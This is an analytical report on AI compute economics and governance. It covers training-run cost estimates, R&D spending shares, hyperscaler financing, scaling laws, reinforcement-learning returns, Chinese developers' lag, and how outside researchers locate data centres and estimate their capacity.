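A company still has its chips after a run, so charging the whole purchase price to one model would be misleading. Cottier and colleagues charge only for the value that the hardware loses while the run lasts, and then add electricity. They assume that hardware loses value because newer hardware offers about 38 per cent more computation per dollar each year. In simplified form, the hardware cost of a run is

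P × e⁻ʳᵃ × r × t

where P is the original price of the chips, servers and network, a is their age in years when training starts, t is the length of the run in years, and r is the rate of depreciation, about 0.32. A three-month run on two-year-old hardware would cost about 4 per cent of the purchase price. Their estimate for GPT-4 is close to this: $800 million to buy the hardware, and $40 million for the run including electricity.

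Estimates based on cloud rental rates grew at nearly the same speed but were about twice as high on average, because renters also pay for the cloud company's profit and other costs. The two methods could diverge more in a shortage. When rental prices rose in early 2026, renters paid more, while owners' chips probably lost value more slowly than the formula assumes.

On the first method, the most expensive run rose from $600,000 for AlphaGo Zero in 2017 to $40 million for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Lohn and Musser's trend line implied a cost of nearly $10 billion for that month. Google's Gemini Ultra used more compute than GPT-4 but cost only $30 million, partly because Google designs its own TPUs and avoids the markup on Nvidia's chips. The estimates for individual models could be wrong by a factor of three to four, or five for those trained on TPUs. The estimated growth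 rate of 2.4-fold a year (95 per cent confidence interval 2.0 to 3.1) is more reliable. If that rate continued, the largest run would cost more than $1 billion in 2027.

AI chips make up 44 per cent of the cost of an average final run, the rest of the servers 29 per cent, networking 17 per cent and energy 9 per cent. For four models (GPT-3, GPT-4, Gemini Ultra and Meta's OPT-175B), Cottier and colleagues also estimated the cost of experiments and research staff:

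| Part of total development cost | Share across the four models |
|---|---|
| Computing hardware | 47–65% |
| Research staff, including equity | 29–49% |
| Energy | 2–6% |

The staff cost figures are the weakest. Cottier and colleagues took the list of contributors to each model, guessed how much of their time each person gave it (with a central estimate of 20 per cent for most models) and multiplied by typical pay. Google listed 941 people for Gemini Ultra and OpenAI listed 284 for GPT-4, but most of that gap may come from how the two companies give credit rather than how many people they paid to work on the models.

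### Why the growth rates differ

Epoch AI, where most of the team worked, has published several growth rates for training costs, and they look inconsistent at first.

| What the estimate covers | Yearly growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| The 45 models, with owned hardware | 2.4-fold | 9 months |
| The same, at cloud rental prices | 2.6-fold | 9 months |
| Owned hardware, without TPU-trained models | 2.9-fold | 8 months |
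| Epoch AI's page of November 2026 | 3.5-fold | 6.6 months |

The doubling time in *Training compute costs are doubling every eight months* (Cottier and Rahman, 2024) matches the third row. Google did not sell TPUs in those years, so Cottier and colleagues had to guess the chips' cost from Nvidia's prices and manufacturing costs. Leaving out models trained on TPUs removes the least certain data, but also about half the sample and the developer with the cheapest chips.

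The last row gives growth in cost, which equals growth in compute divided by growth in price-performance. The same calculation gives the ninefold growth in spending implied by Dafoe's figures. Epoch AI puts growth in compute at fivefold and growth in price-performance at 1.49-fold, so cost grows about 3.4-fold (5 ÷ 1.49).

The agreement with 3.5 is a little lucky. The compute trend starts in 2020, while the price-performance trend starts in 2023 and covers only chips. Price-performance also improved unevenly. It hardly improved until the middle of 2024, then roughly doubled as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell chips. With the older rate of 38 per cent a year, the answer would be 3.6. Epoch AI also measures price-performance in constant dollars, so allowing for 3 per cent inflation would raise the answer from 3.4 to 3.5. None of these adjustments matters much.

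The 2024 paper and the 2026 page disagree about how fast compute grew. If costs grew 2.4-fold a year and price-performance 1.38-fold, compute must have grown about 3.3-fold a year, well below the page's fivefold. The paper covers models of all kinds since 2016, while the page's compute trend covers only the leading language models since 2020. Language models became the most expensive kind during those years, so one would expect their trend to be steeper.

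Starting from GPT-4's $40 million, training costs would reach $1.3 billion after four years if they grew 2.4-fold a year, and $6 billion if they grew 3.5-fold. The higher figure depends on compute having continued to grow fivefold a year, which nobody outside the companies can fully check. In May 2026, Epoch AI's Josh You acknowledged that there was little data on the training compute of closed frontier models after early 2025.

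### What the final run leaves out

GPT-5 fits the premise least well. OpenAI released it in August 2025, about six months after GPT-4.5, and it was more capable but probably took less compute to train. OpenAI has not published a figure for either model. The likely explanation is that it built GPT-5 on a smaller model and put more effort into the later stages of training, which teach a model to reason through problems. One exception doesn't overturn a trend fitted to dozens of models with a lot of scatter, and Gemini Ultra had also cost less than GPT-4. But the trend doesn't mean that each new leading model will need a bigger final training run.

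The Chinese developer DeepSeek reported that training its V3 model had cost a few million dollars, which seemed to be stronger evidence against the premise. But the figure covered only the final run, not earlier research and experiments, and DeepSeek calculated it as if it had rented the chips by the hour. By Cottier and colleagues' method, buying the hardware for a run usually costs ten to a hundred times as much as the run itself, so a company that wanted to own the chips for a $5 million run might need $50 million or more up front.

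It is now a little clearer how much the experiments add to the cost, because two smaller Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to disclose their R&D compute spending when they listed their shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those totals with the estimated cost of the final runs behind each company's released models, and adds an earlier estimate for OpenAI.

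| Developer | Period of spending | R&D compute | Share spent on final runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 2024 | $5 billion | 9.6% |
| Z.ai | July 2024 to June 2025 | $216 million | 12.3% |
| MiniMax | October 2024 to September 2025 | $141 million | 22.6% |

Some of the rest went on models that the companies never released. Denain and Wu estimated the cost of a final run by converting its FLOP into chip-hours and multiplying by a rental price of $1.50 to $3.00 an hour. They assumed that the chips reached 15 to 35 per cent of their rated speed in the main part of training. Together, these ranges allow the cost to vary more than fourfold. MiniMax's share also depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, whose training could have cost between $5 million and $51 million. The exact percentages are therefore uncertain, but the estimates would have to be far off for final runs to make up most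 of the spending at all three companies.

These are shares of spending. Final runs probably account for a larger share of the operations performed, because chips sit idle more often during experiments, when researchers are fixing bugs or waiting for the next job.

If DeepSeek had followed the same spending pattern, it would have spent between $22 million and $52 million on R&D compute alongside a $5 million final run. That is still far less than OpenAI's $5 billion, but a university department could no longer afford it.

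The new ratios also cast doubt on the earlier estimates of total development cost. Cottier and colleagues estimated the hardware cost of the whole GPT-4 project at $90 million, a little over twice that of the final run. They had assumed that a model's total compute was 1.2 to 4 times that of its final run. In Denain and Wu's data, the multiple is between 4 and 10. Part of the gap arises because Denain and Wu include research that contributed to no particular model. But the gap suggests that the final run was already a smaller part of the expense than people assumed when they wrote rules based on it.

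Total spending may be a poor measure of what it costs to reach the frontier. If nine-tenths of the money goes on finding out what works, a rival who learns this from publications, rumours or the leader's own model might avoid most of the expense, and the cost would rise only for whoever got there first. MiniMax is consistent with this, since it spent a larger share on final runs and Anthropic has accused it of drawing more than 13 million exchanges from Claude to train its own models. Z.ai is not, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* argues that borrowed ideas probably can't make up for a tenfold difference in compute. Even a follower that instantly understood a new method would need perhaps three months for its own training run, and the leaders would advance in that time.

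Data from three companies are too few to establish how much imitation saves, but they do show that followers still pay for many of their own experiments.

### The whole computing bill

OpenAI planned to triple its computing bill in 2026, to $50 billion. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* estimates that Anthropic's bill has grown even faster, fourfold a year compared with OpenAI's threefold. It reports that Anthropic spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

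Some of this money pays for inference, which is a cost of serving customers rather than developing models. The only recent breakdown for a leading developer is for Anthropic in 2025. According to Epoch AI, which relied on press reports of the company's own projections, Anthropic spent $4.1 billion on training and $2.7 billion on inference, out of total costs of $9.7 billion. Training therefore took about 60 per cent of its compute budget.

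There is no such split between R&D and inference for OpenAI in 2026, but the premise holds under a wide range of guesses. OpenAI spent $5 billion on R&D compute in 2024. That amount would have grown by 2026 unless inference took at least 90 per cent of the $50 billion compute spending. If inference took two-thirds, about $17 billion would remain for R&D, more than three times the 2024 figure. Development spending therefore almost certainly rose over the same period, even though GPT-5 used a smaller final training run than GPT-4.5.

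Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) describes the combination of cheaper computing and higher bills as a Jevons paradox, after the nineteenth-century economist who observed that more efficient steam engines had increased Britain's use of coal. For AI developers, cheaper computing makes more experiments worth running and more customers worth serving. Customer revenue also helps fund this spending, whereas in 2018 a laboratory could raise its spending only as fast as a parent company or investors allowed. The combined yearly revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, projected from their most recent sales, rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026, according to Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number*.

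### Old capabilities get cheaper

Frontier training has become more expensive, but the price of any fixed capability has fallen. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown explained how both can happen at once in their 2023 paper *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Better chips and algorithms make it cheaper each year to train a model to a given standard. More organizations can then afford to reach that standard, which is the access effect. An organization with a given budget can also train a better model, which is the performance effect. The richest developers benefit from the performance effect too. They discover new capabilities first, and others reach them later at a lower price.

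OpenAI's *AI and efficiency* found that the transformer, a new design for translation systems, matched the results of a system from three years earlier with 61 times less training compute. The compute needed to reach one standard of image recognition halved every 17 months, a 1.6-fold improvement each year.

At that slower rate, and with price-performance growing 1.49-fold a year, a fixed capability gets about 2.4 times cheaper each year. If language models improved at the same pace, matching GPT-4 would cost a little over $1 million four years after the original $40 million run. Over the same four years, the cost of a frontier run would have grown to between $1.3 billion and $6 billion, based on the two growth rates above. The image-recognition rate is only a stand-in for a language-model rate, but the gap is too wide for a different rate to close.

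CNAS concluded that rising costs might leave an oligopoly at the frontier, while capabilities that had once been the best in the world spread quickly. A university that wants to study the newest models needs more help from public computing programmes every year, and probably needs access to a company's model because no plausible grant would pay for training one, whereas a university that can work with models a few years old needs less help every year. Rules that rely on high costs to limit the number of developers keep working only at the frontier, which is the same limit Heim and colleagues described for rules about compute.

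### How much longer can spending grow?

OpenAI observed in 2018 that the world spent $1 trillion a year on hardware, so absolute limits on the growth of training were far away. By May 2026, annual capital spending on AI alone was heading for about $1 trillion. Epoch AI calculated that this was almost 1 per cent of world GDP and 3 per cent of American GDP.

Most of the money comes from the hyperscalers. Analysts' forecasts of their AI spending for 2026 rose from about $485 billion in January to $730 billion in July, according to The Next Web (2026). Epoch AI fitted trends to the accounts of Amazon, Google's parent Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle from early 2023 to early 2026. Their capital spending was growing about 70 per cent a year, while their operating cash flow was growing 23 per cent. If those trends continued, capital spending would overtake operating cash flow around the third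 quarter of 2026.

Oracle's capital spending already exceeded the cash from its operations, and Amazon's was about to. Alphabet's would follow in early 2027, Meta's later that year and Microsoft's in 2028. In the year to March 2026, Amazon's operations brought in 30 per cent more cash than a year earlier, but the company had only $1.2 billion left after capital spending, down from about $26 billion.

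A company can keep building after its capital spending exceeds its operating cash, but it needs outside money to do so. All five remain profitable because accountants spread the cost of a data centre over its useful life, even though the company pays at the start. If spending and operating cash were equal in late 2026 and both trends continued, the five would have to raise 28 per cent of their capital spending from elsewhere a year later, and 48 per cent the year after that. They have already begun to raise outside money. Alphabet raised $85 billion by selling shares, according to The Decoder's *Hyperscalers may soon be unable to fund their AI buildout*, and FactSet (2026) reports that the five are also turning to debt and large leases.

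Lenders have so far been willing to fund AI compute. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026), by Campbell Hutcheson, traces the financing of a $50 billion programme that Anthropic announced in November 2025, when its annualized revenue was below $9 billion. Investors committed $34.5 billion of debt to a company that buys TPU systems and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Five other projects borrowed $15.2 billion to build the data centres. If Anthropic stops paying for the TPUs, the lenders can recover money from them, and the chip designer Broadcom covers most of any remaining loss. Google gives similar support to the data centres.

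Hutcheson concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit. That seems right for the next year or two, but the TPU lenders relied heavily on Broadcom's credit. Only $4.5 billion of the debt came without Broadcom's backing, and its interest rate was 8.5 per cent, compared with 5.75 per cent for the largest backed portion. Broadcom and Google both profit from selling or renting out TPUs, and both would lose heavily if demand for AI fell. Google's parent is also one of the companies running short of spare cash. Such guarantees let the industry borrow more, but they leave the risk with a small group of companies that are exposed to the same downturn.

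A limit on the length of training runs could also raise the capital that each new model needs. Training time for leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year, and Epoch AI expects it to reach about nine months around 2027. Runs longer than that stop making economic sense. Longer runs have let developers get more out of each cluster, so with compute growing fivefold a year, run length 1.4-fold and price-performance 1.49-fold, the purchase price of the hardware has to grow only 2.4-fold a year. This is close to the 2.5-fold that Cottier and colleagues measured for 2016 to 2023. Once runs stop getting longer, the purchase price has to grow 3.4-fold a year to keep compute on the same trend.

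Growth at that pace can't last long from such a high base. If the leading developers had used up the spare computing capacity that others now hold, their compute could grow only as fast as the world's. For it to keep quadrupling every year, world spending on AI hardware and data centres would have to grow about 2.7-fold a year, even with cheaper chips. Starting from $1 trillion in 2027, that spending would reach $19 trillion in 2030, more than a sixth of today's world output. Lohn and Musser made the same argument with an earlier date, but this version is stronger because it starts from money that companies are already spending. Like them, Epoch AI expects growth to slow rather than stop, unless AI greatly speeds up the economy.

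A slowdown in cost growth would weaken the premise gradually. If the largest training run cost $1 billion in 2027 and spending on the largest runs then stayed flat, better hardware alone would cut the cost of repeating the 2027 run to about $140 million by 2032, and better algorithms would cut it further. Most universities still couldn't afford it, but many more companies and governments could, and their models would be closer to the best ones than a five-year-old model is today.

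## Does more computing power still yield more capable AI?

Yes, but a bigger pre-training run is no longer the only important way to turn compute into capability. The premise was originally about pre-training, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Since late 2024, developers have also made rapid progress by letting models work longer on each question and by using reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and training strengthens whatever led to success. Better algorithms and data have also reduced the compute needed for any given level of capability, though researchers disagree widely about how fast. More compute still yields more capable AI, but the number of operations in one training run is now a poor guide to how capable a model will be.

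### The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, found the kind of power law that Sastry and colleagues relied on four years later. They trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. When they divided the compute well between model size and data, the loss was proportional to compute raised to the power −0.050, so ten times the compute cut the loss by 11 per cent. They saw no sign of the trend ending, but noted that it had to flatten before the loss reached zero.

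Kaplan and colleagues' advice to spend extra compute mostly on larger models turned out to be wrong. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues trained more than 400 models and found that model size and training data should grow at the same rate. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens (words or fragments of words). An earlier model, Gopher, had used about the same compute with four times as many parameters and less than a quarter of the text. Chinchilla beat Gopher by more than seven points on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge.

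*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (2024) explains that the two groups disagreed partly because Kaplan and colleagues used smaller models and, unlike Hoffmann and colleagues, did not count the parameters that encode the vocabulary.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with this formula:

L(N, D) = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect model would have, because nobody can fully predict the next word of a text. The second term is the extra loss from limited model size, and the third is that from limited training. Training takes about 6ND operations, since each token needs about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four more to adjust the weights.

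*Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) found errors in the published constants, caused mainly by the fitting program stopping too early. The researchers refitted the formula to 240 results read off a chart and got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2,085.43 and β = 0.3658. These values imply that a developer should use about 20 tokens per parameter, as Chinchilla did. The table applies these values to Chinchilla and to a model with a hundred times as much training compute.

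| | Chinchilla's budget | A hundred times more |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP | 5.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP |
| Parameters | 70 billion | 700 billion |
| Training tokens | 1.4 trillion | 14 trillion |
| Unavoidable loss | 1.817 | 1.817 |
| Loss from limited model size | 0.082 | 0.037 |
| Loss from limited training | 0.075 | 0.032 |
| Total loss | 1.974 | 1.886 |

Increasing the computing budget a hundredfold removes more than half of the avoidable loss but only 4 per cent of the total. The geometric mean probability that the model assigns to the correct next token rises from 13.9 to 15.2 per cent. A further hundredfold increase would lower the loss by less than half as much, so the scaling laws themselves predict diminishing returns.

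Both columns are extrapolations, because the largest model used to fit the formula had about 16 billion parameters. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that the formula's predictions became less accurate as the compute gap between the fitted models and the predicted ones grew.

### Did larger training runs stop paying?

In late 2024, people in the industry began to say that returns to larger pre-training runs were shrinking. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (May 2025) still treated this as an open question.

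OpenAI's GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, is a useful test of whether more pre-training still helps, because it used a lot of training compute and was not a reasoning model. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. GPT-4.5 scored 137.6, higher than any earlier non-reasoning model and up from 126.2 for GPT-4 two years earlier. More pre-training evidently still improved models, but OpenAI's o1, a reasoning model released two months before GPT-4.5, scored 142.7.

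o1 was one of the first reasoning models, which write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check, such as mathematics and code. DeepSeek's models allow a fairly clean comparison, because the company built its reasoning model R1 on the same base model as V3. R1 came out less than a month after V3 and scored 6.6 points higher, on Epoch AI's figures. At the pace of models without reasoning, that gain would have taken about a year.

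Epoch AI calculates that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning. Progress sped up at about the time people said scaling was running out.

### Why the trend doesn't settle the cause

The acceleration is weak evidence that compute caused the progress. Training compute followed the same trend of fivefold yearly growth before and after reasoning models appeared. If that growth alone had set the pace of progress, the pace should not have doubled.

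Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) lists several changes that came within a few months of each other: developers used more reinforcement learning, spent more compute on inference and trained models to produce reasoning steps. A trend line can't separate their effects. The date of the acceleration is also uncertain, since Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts it in April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models.

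The acceleration may also be narrower than the index suggests. Epoch AI found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming. The exception was WeirdML, a test in which a model has only five attempts to submit working code and can't use outside tools. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can check the answers, so skills that are harder to check may have improved more slowly.

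Comparing models gives somewhat better evidence about compute. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) attributes 80 to 90 per cent of performance differences at the frontier to training compute. Among smaller models, some developers were up to 61 times more compute-efficient than others. Compute therefore seems to explain performance much better at the frontier than among small models. But the study measured performance with one benchmark, MMLU-Pro, and such a comparison can't fully rule out that the developers with the most compute also had better data and researchers.

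### Better algorithms as the rival explanation

The rival explanation is that researchers have learned to do more with each operation, and some cases support it. OpenAI's small model gpt-oss-20b, released in August 2025, took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 had five years earlier. It scored 136.8 on the ECI, within a point of GPT-4.5, though the uncertainty is large. GPT-5 scored 12 points higher than GPT-4.5 and probably took less compute to train.

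Estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves vary widely. Anson Ho and colleagues calculated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of performance fell nearly threefold a year. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests a sixtyfold annual fall, and a rerun without some of the models still gave an average of 44-fold. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess of tenfold, with an 80 per cent interval of 2 to 50. It found error bars in the literature ranging from 1.1-fold to 300-fold.

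The estimates differ so much partly because public data on training compute are scarce and partly because the estimates measure different things. The sixtyfold figure is for matching an existing capability. A follower can do this with little compute by distillation, which means training a small model to imitate a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97 per cent of the larger model's performance with 3 per cent of its training compute. But somebody had to train the larger model first, so this rate doesn't apply to advancing the frontier.

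Compute's share of progress depends on how fast efficiency grows. If compute grows fivefold a year and efficiency threefold, developers gain the equivalent of fifteen times as much compute each year. On a logarithmic scale, compute supplies 59 per cent of that gain. Its share falls to 41 per cent if efficiency grows tenfold and to 28 per cent if efficiency grows sixtyfold, so on the higher estimates better methods contribute more than extra compute. These shares assume that compute and efficiency improve independently, but the best experimental evidence suggests that they don't.

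### Gains that appear only at large scale

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed improvements from a small modern language model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same loss. Most improvements reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, all the changes they tested, including the move from LSTMs (an older kind of neural network) to Transformers (the kind almost all current language models use), reduced it by a factor of 7.9. Ho and colleagues had estimated a 22,000-fold gain between 2012 and 2023.

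Gundlach and colleagues think most of the missing gain depends on scale. A Transformer's loss falls faster than an LSTM's as compute increases, so the Transformer's advantage grows. In their experiments it was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. Extended to the compute budgets of 2023, their results imply a 352-fold gain from the switch to early Transformers and a further 3.7-fold gain from Chinchilla's recipe. Together these two changes account for 88 per cent, on a logarithmic scale, of a total gain of 3,360-fold. A developer using only 10¹⁶ FLOP would have gained perhaps twentyfold from algorithms over roughly the same period, less than the 32-fold gain from better hardware that Moore's law implies over ten years.

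If this is right, much of what looks like an alternative to compute depends on having it. But the evidence for the size of the effect is thin. The models had at most 29 million parameters, and Epoch AI points out that the LSTM experiments stopped below 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate the trend across five orders of magnitude. The total is also lower than Ho and colleagues' estimate by a factor of 6.5.

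*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) gives an extreme version of the idea as a formula, C = min(A, T) × T, where C is capability, A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. Whenever T is smaller than A, better algorithms add nothing until the developer gets more compute. But the paper suggests that researchers may have found algorithms suited to large budgets because their budgets were growing. With fewer chips, they might have looked for, and found, more algorithms that work well at small scale. Gundlach and colleagues' results are compatible with either account, so they don't show how much progress would slow if compute stopped growing.

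In *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (September 2026), Patel and Han combined the open model designs of each year from 2019 to 2025 with the public text collections of each year. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, better data produced a 12-fold gain over the period and better model design a 3.7-fold gain. Multiplying the two would give 44-fold, but the joint gain was 1.57-fold a year, or only 15-fold over six years, so the two kinds of improvement must overlap. Patel and Han add that the main value of better designs may have been to make very large training runs possible, which a small experiment can't measure.

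Better data can also make progress look more general than it is. *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) observes that the Chinese model Qwen3 was trained on vast amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, while Meta's older Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages. Qwen3 would naturally do better on tests of mathematics and code. Some improvements in data also depend on compute, because developers use existing models to write synthetic data and train classifiers to filter web pages.

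### Does reinforcement learning scale?

In a November 2025 paper, *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning is a much worse use of extra compute than it first appeared. He compared two charts, published by OpenAI with o1, of the model's scores on AIME, a mathematics competition for school students. Using 100 times as much inference compute raised the score from about 20 to 80 per cent, while 100 times as much reinforcement learning raised it only from about 33 to 66 per cent. The slope for reinforcement learning is about half as steep, so a rise from 20 to 80 per cent would take 10,000 times as much of it.

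A later chart for o3 was roughly consistent with this, showing a rise from 26 to 88 per cent over a 10,000-fold increase. Ord also found that o3, which had ten times as much reinforcement learning as o1, matched o1's performance with about a third of the tokens. GPT-5 had a similar advantage over o3, but this is weaker evidence because Ord had to assume that GPT-5 had received another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning.

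Adding reinforcement learning was still worthwhile at first because developers started with so little of it. The table, based on Ord's argument, shows how quickly the computing power needed for further gains grows. Ord estimates that each tenfold increase in the computing power used for reinforcement learning improves a model about as much as letting it write three times as many tokens.

| Reinforcement learning as a multiple of pre-training compute | Increase in total training compute |
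|---|---|
| From 0.01 to 0.1 | 1.09-fold |
| From 0.1 to 1 | 1.8-fold |
| From 1 to 10 | 5.5-fold |
| From 10 to 100 | 9.2-fold |

A chart from xAI suggested that by July 2025 its Grok 4 had used as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pre-training, and Ord thought other leading developers were not far behind. He estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take about a million times more reinforcement learning, which is impossible. He expected perhaps another jump or two in reasoning ability, after which developers would have to rely on longer inference. This is less attractive because developers pay for inference each time someone uses the model, whereas they pay for training once.

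Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (February 2026) argued in reply that this burden doesn't last. In April 2025, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million tokens to solve 27 per cent of FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed about 5 million. Its tokens cost more, so the total cost fell roughly threefold in eight months, equivalent to fivefold a year. Epoch AI thinks the cost of reaching a given capability generally falls 5- to 10-fold a year, although benchmarks may overstate the decline.

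The reply also questions the 10,000-fold figure. Ord read it from a few points on charts whose axes had no absolute numbers. OpenAI also had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the cost. In another group's experiments, a better training method more than doubled the slope, though at a much smaller scale. Doubling the slope would reduce Ord's 10,000-fold figure to 100-fold, and the million-fold increase for a new GPT generation to 1,000-fold.

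Epoch AI is more convincing on the exact numbers, but Ord's point about the starting base doesn't depend on them. A developer can raise a small part of its budget a thousandfold without much trouble, but not a part that already makes up half the budget. The slowdown he predicted had not appeared by mid-2026, when the best ECI score had risen from 153.1 to 162.5 in under seven months. He could still be right, since he had allowed for another jump or two and longer inference may account for much of the gain.

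The two sides agree that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes through longer chains of reasoning. A model's capability therefore depends partly on how much compute its user uses for each question, not on training compute alone.

### Developers with fewer chips

Chinese companies have much less compute than American ones, so their results offer another test. Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 157.3 on the ECI in July 2026, and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 in August. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had scored 162.5 in June. An American model first passed Kimi K3's score in March, which puts Moonshot a little over four months behind. DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 149.2 in April, slightly below GPT-5's score from eight months earlier.

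When methods improve quickly, even a large shortage of compute produces only a modest delay, so a short lag behind the leader is consistent with the premise that compute matters. Suppose that compute grows fivefold each year and efficiency improves threefold to tenfold, for a combined gain of 15 to 50 times. A developer with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods would then be 7 to 10 months behind.

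Z.ai spent about one twenty-third as much on R&D compute in the year to June 2025 as OpenAI did in 2024. On the same assumptions, Z.ai should have been 10 to 14 months behind OpenAI. Its GLM-4.6 scored 141.3 in September 2025, just below o1's score from nine months earlier. That is slightly better than expected from the two budgets, but the comparison is rough because the spending periods differ and Z.ai may have paid a different price for its compute.

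Moonshot's four-month lag would correspond to having only 2.5 to 4 times less computing power than the leaders. If the real gap in computing power was larger, which seems likely, Moonshot made up the rest with better methods or by learning from the leaders. Benchmarks may also overstate its models' capabilities, since Epoch AI warns that heavily distilled models tend to do disproportionately well on them and to be more brittle in use.

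*Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) points out that leaders can slow this kind of catching up by keeping their methods secret, although followers should still catch up in the long run if some progress is shared. According to Epoch AI, models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, have trailed the best closed models by about four months since January 2026, and the gap has been widening slightly.

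Huawei's Eric Xu has admitted that there is a chip shortage, which suggests that Chinese companies don't think clever methods are enough. He sells the chips, so he has an interest in saying demand is strong, but the scale of smuggling supports his claim. Strong demand still doesn't establish that more compute would make Chinese models more capable, because a company may want chips mainly to serve more customers.

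### How much depends on the wording

The premise that more compute yields more capable AI holds best among a single developer's models. With the same methods and good data, more compute gives a better model, and the scaling experiments tested this directly. Compute is least reliable for comparing models from different years or developers. Chinchilla and Gopher used the same compute with very different results, and gpt-oss-20b and GPT-3 are a more extreme example.

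Export controls and national computing programmes depend on an intermediate version of the premise, that a developer with much more total compute stays ahead. This has held, but the evidence from China suggests that the lead is several months to a year. Governments that withhold chips can therefore expect to delay a rival from reaching a given capability, but not to prevent it.

A slowdown in compute growth would be a better test of compute's role than any trend so far, because compute, data and algorithms have all advanced together. In May 2025, Redwood Research expected compute growth to slow by around 2029, as investment or factory capacity ran short, and thought AI progress might slow two or three years later. If progress continued at full speed long after that, the view that something other than compute drives it would look much stronger.

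## Can large AI computing still be seen, counted and withheld?

In 2024, Sastry and colleagues claimed four properties for compute. Three of them, detectability, quantifiability and excludability, have mostly held, but to different degrees. Outside researchers can find the data centres big enough to train frontier models and estimate their size, though they miss many smaller ones. Chips remain easy to count, but leading developers now often keep secret how many operations went into a particular model. Excludability, the ability to withhold compute, has held least well. The United States has kept most of the best chips away from Chinese companies, but some chips reached them anyway, and until November 2026 American rules did not clearly stop them from renting more abroad.

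### Finding a data centre from outside

A large AI data centre is hard to disguise because almost all the electricity it uses turns into heat. Epoch AI's *Methodology* lists the features its researchers use to tell one from a warehouse in satellite images: cooling units with fans, a row of backup generators and an electrical substation. The researchers usually learn where to look from company announcements and local news, but they sometimes find other sites by chance. While looking for part of a Meta data centre in the New Albany Business Park, they found sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

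American companies normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators, and the application lists the number of generators and how much power each supplies. Cooling equipment gives a separate estimate of a data centre's power. Researchers counted seven cooling towers with two 5.5-metre fans each at a Google building in Omaha, and their model converted these into 210.5 megawatts of cooling. The water flow in a permit document gave an estimate of about 212 megawatts.

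The method can also produce large errors. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, the researchers mistook one kind of cooling equipment for another and estimated 1.5 gigawatts, unrealistic for a building of that size. Epoch AI now expects 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power, the electricity that the computing equipment draws, to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. Epoch AI tuned its cooling model partly on the same sites it used to check it, so errors at new sites may be somewhat larger.

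### From megawatts to H100-equivalents

The largest known AI data centre is SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, which Epoch AI put at 1.5 million H100-equivalents on 5 November 2026. The first stage, which the owner described as one gigawatt, used about 550,000 of Nvidia's GB200 and GB300 chips, according to Hardwareluxx's *Colossus 2 Supercomputer*. The conversion from power to computing capacity goes like this for a site with a gigawatt of IT power, filled with GB200s:

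1. Each chip draws up to 1.2 kilowatts. Epoch AI multiplies this by 1.74 to cover the rest of the server, the network and other equipment, which gives about 2.09 kilowatts per chip.
2. A gigawatt is a million kilowatts, so the site can run about 479,000 chips.
3. Each chip performs about 5,000 trillion 8-bit operations a second, or 2.53 times as many as an H100. The site therefore has about 1.21 million H100-equivalents.

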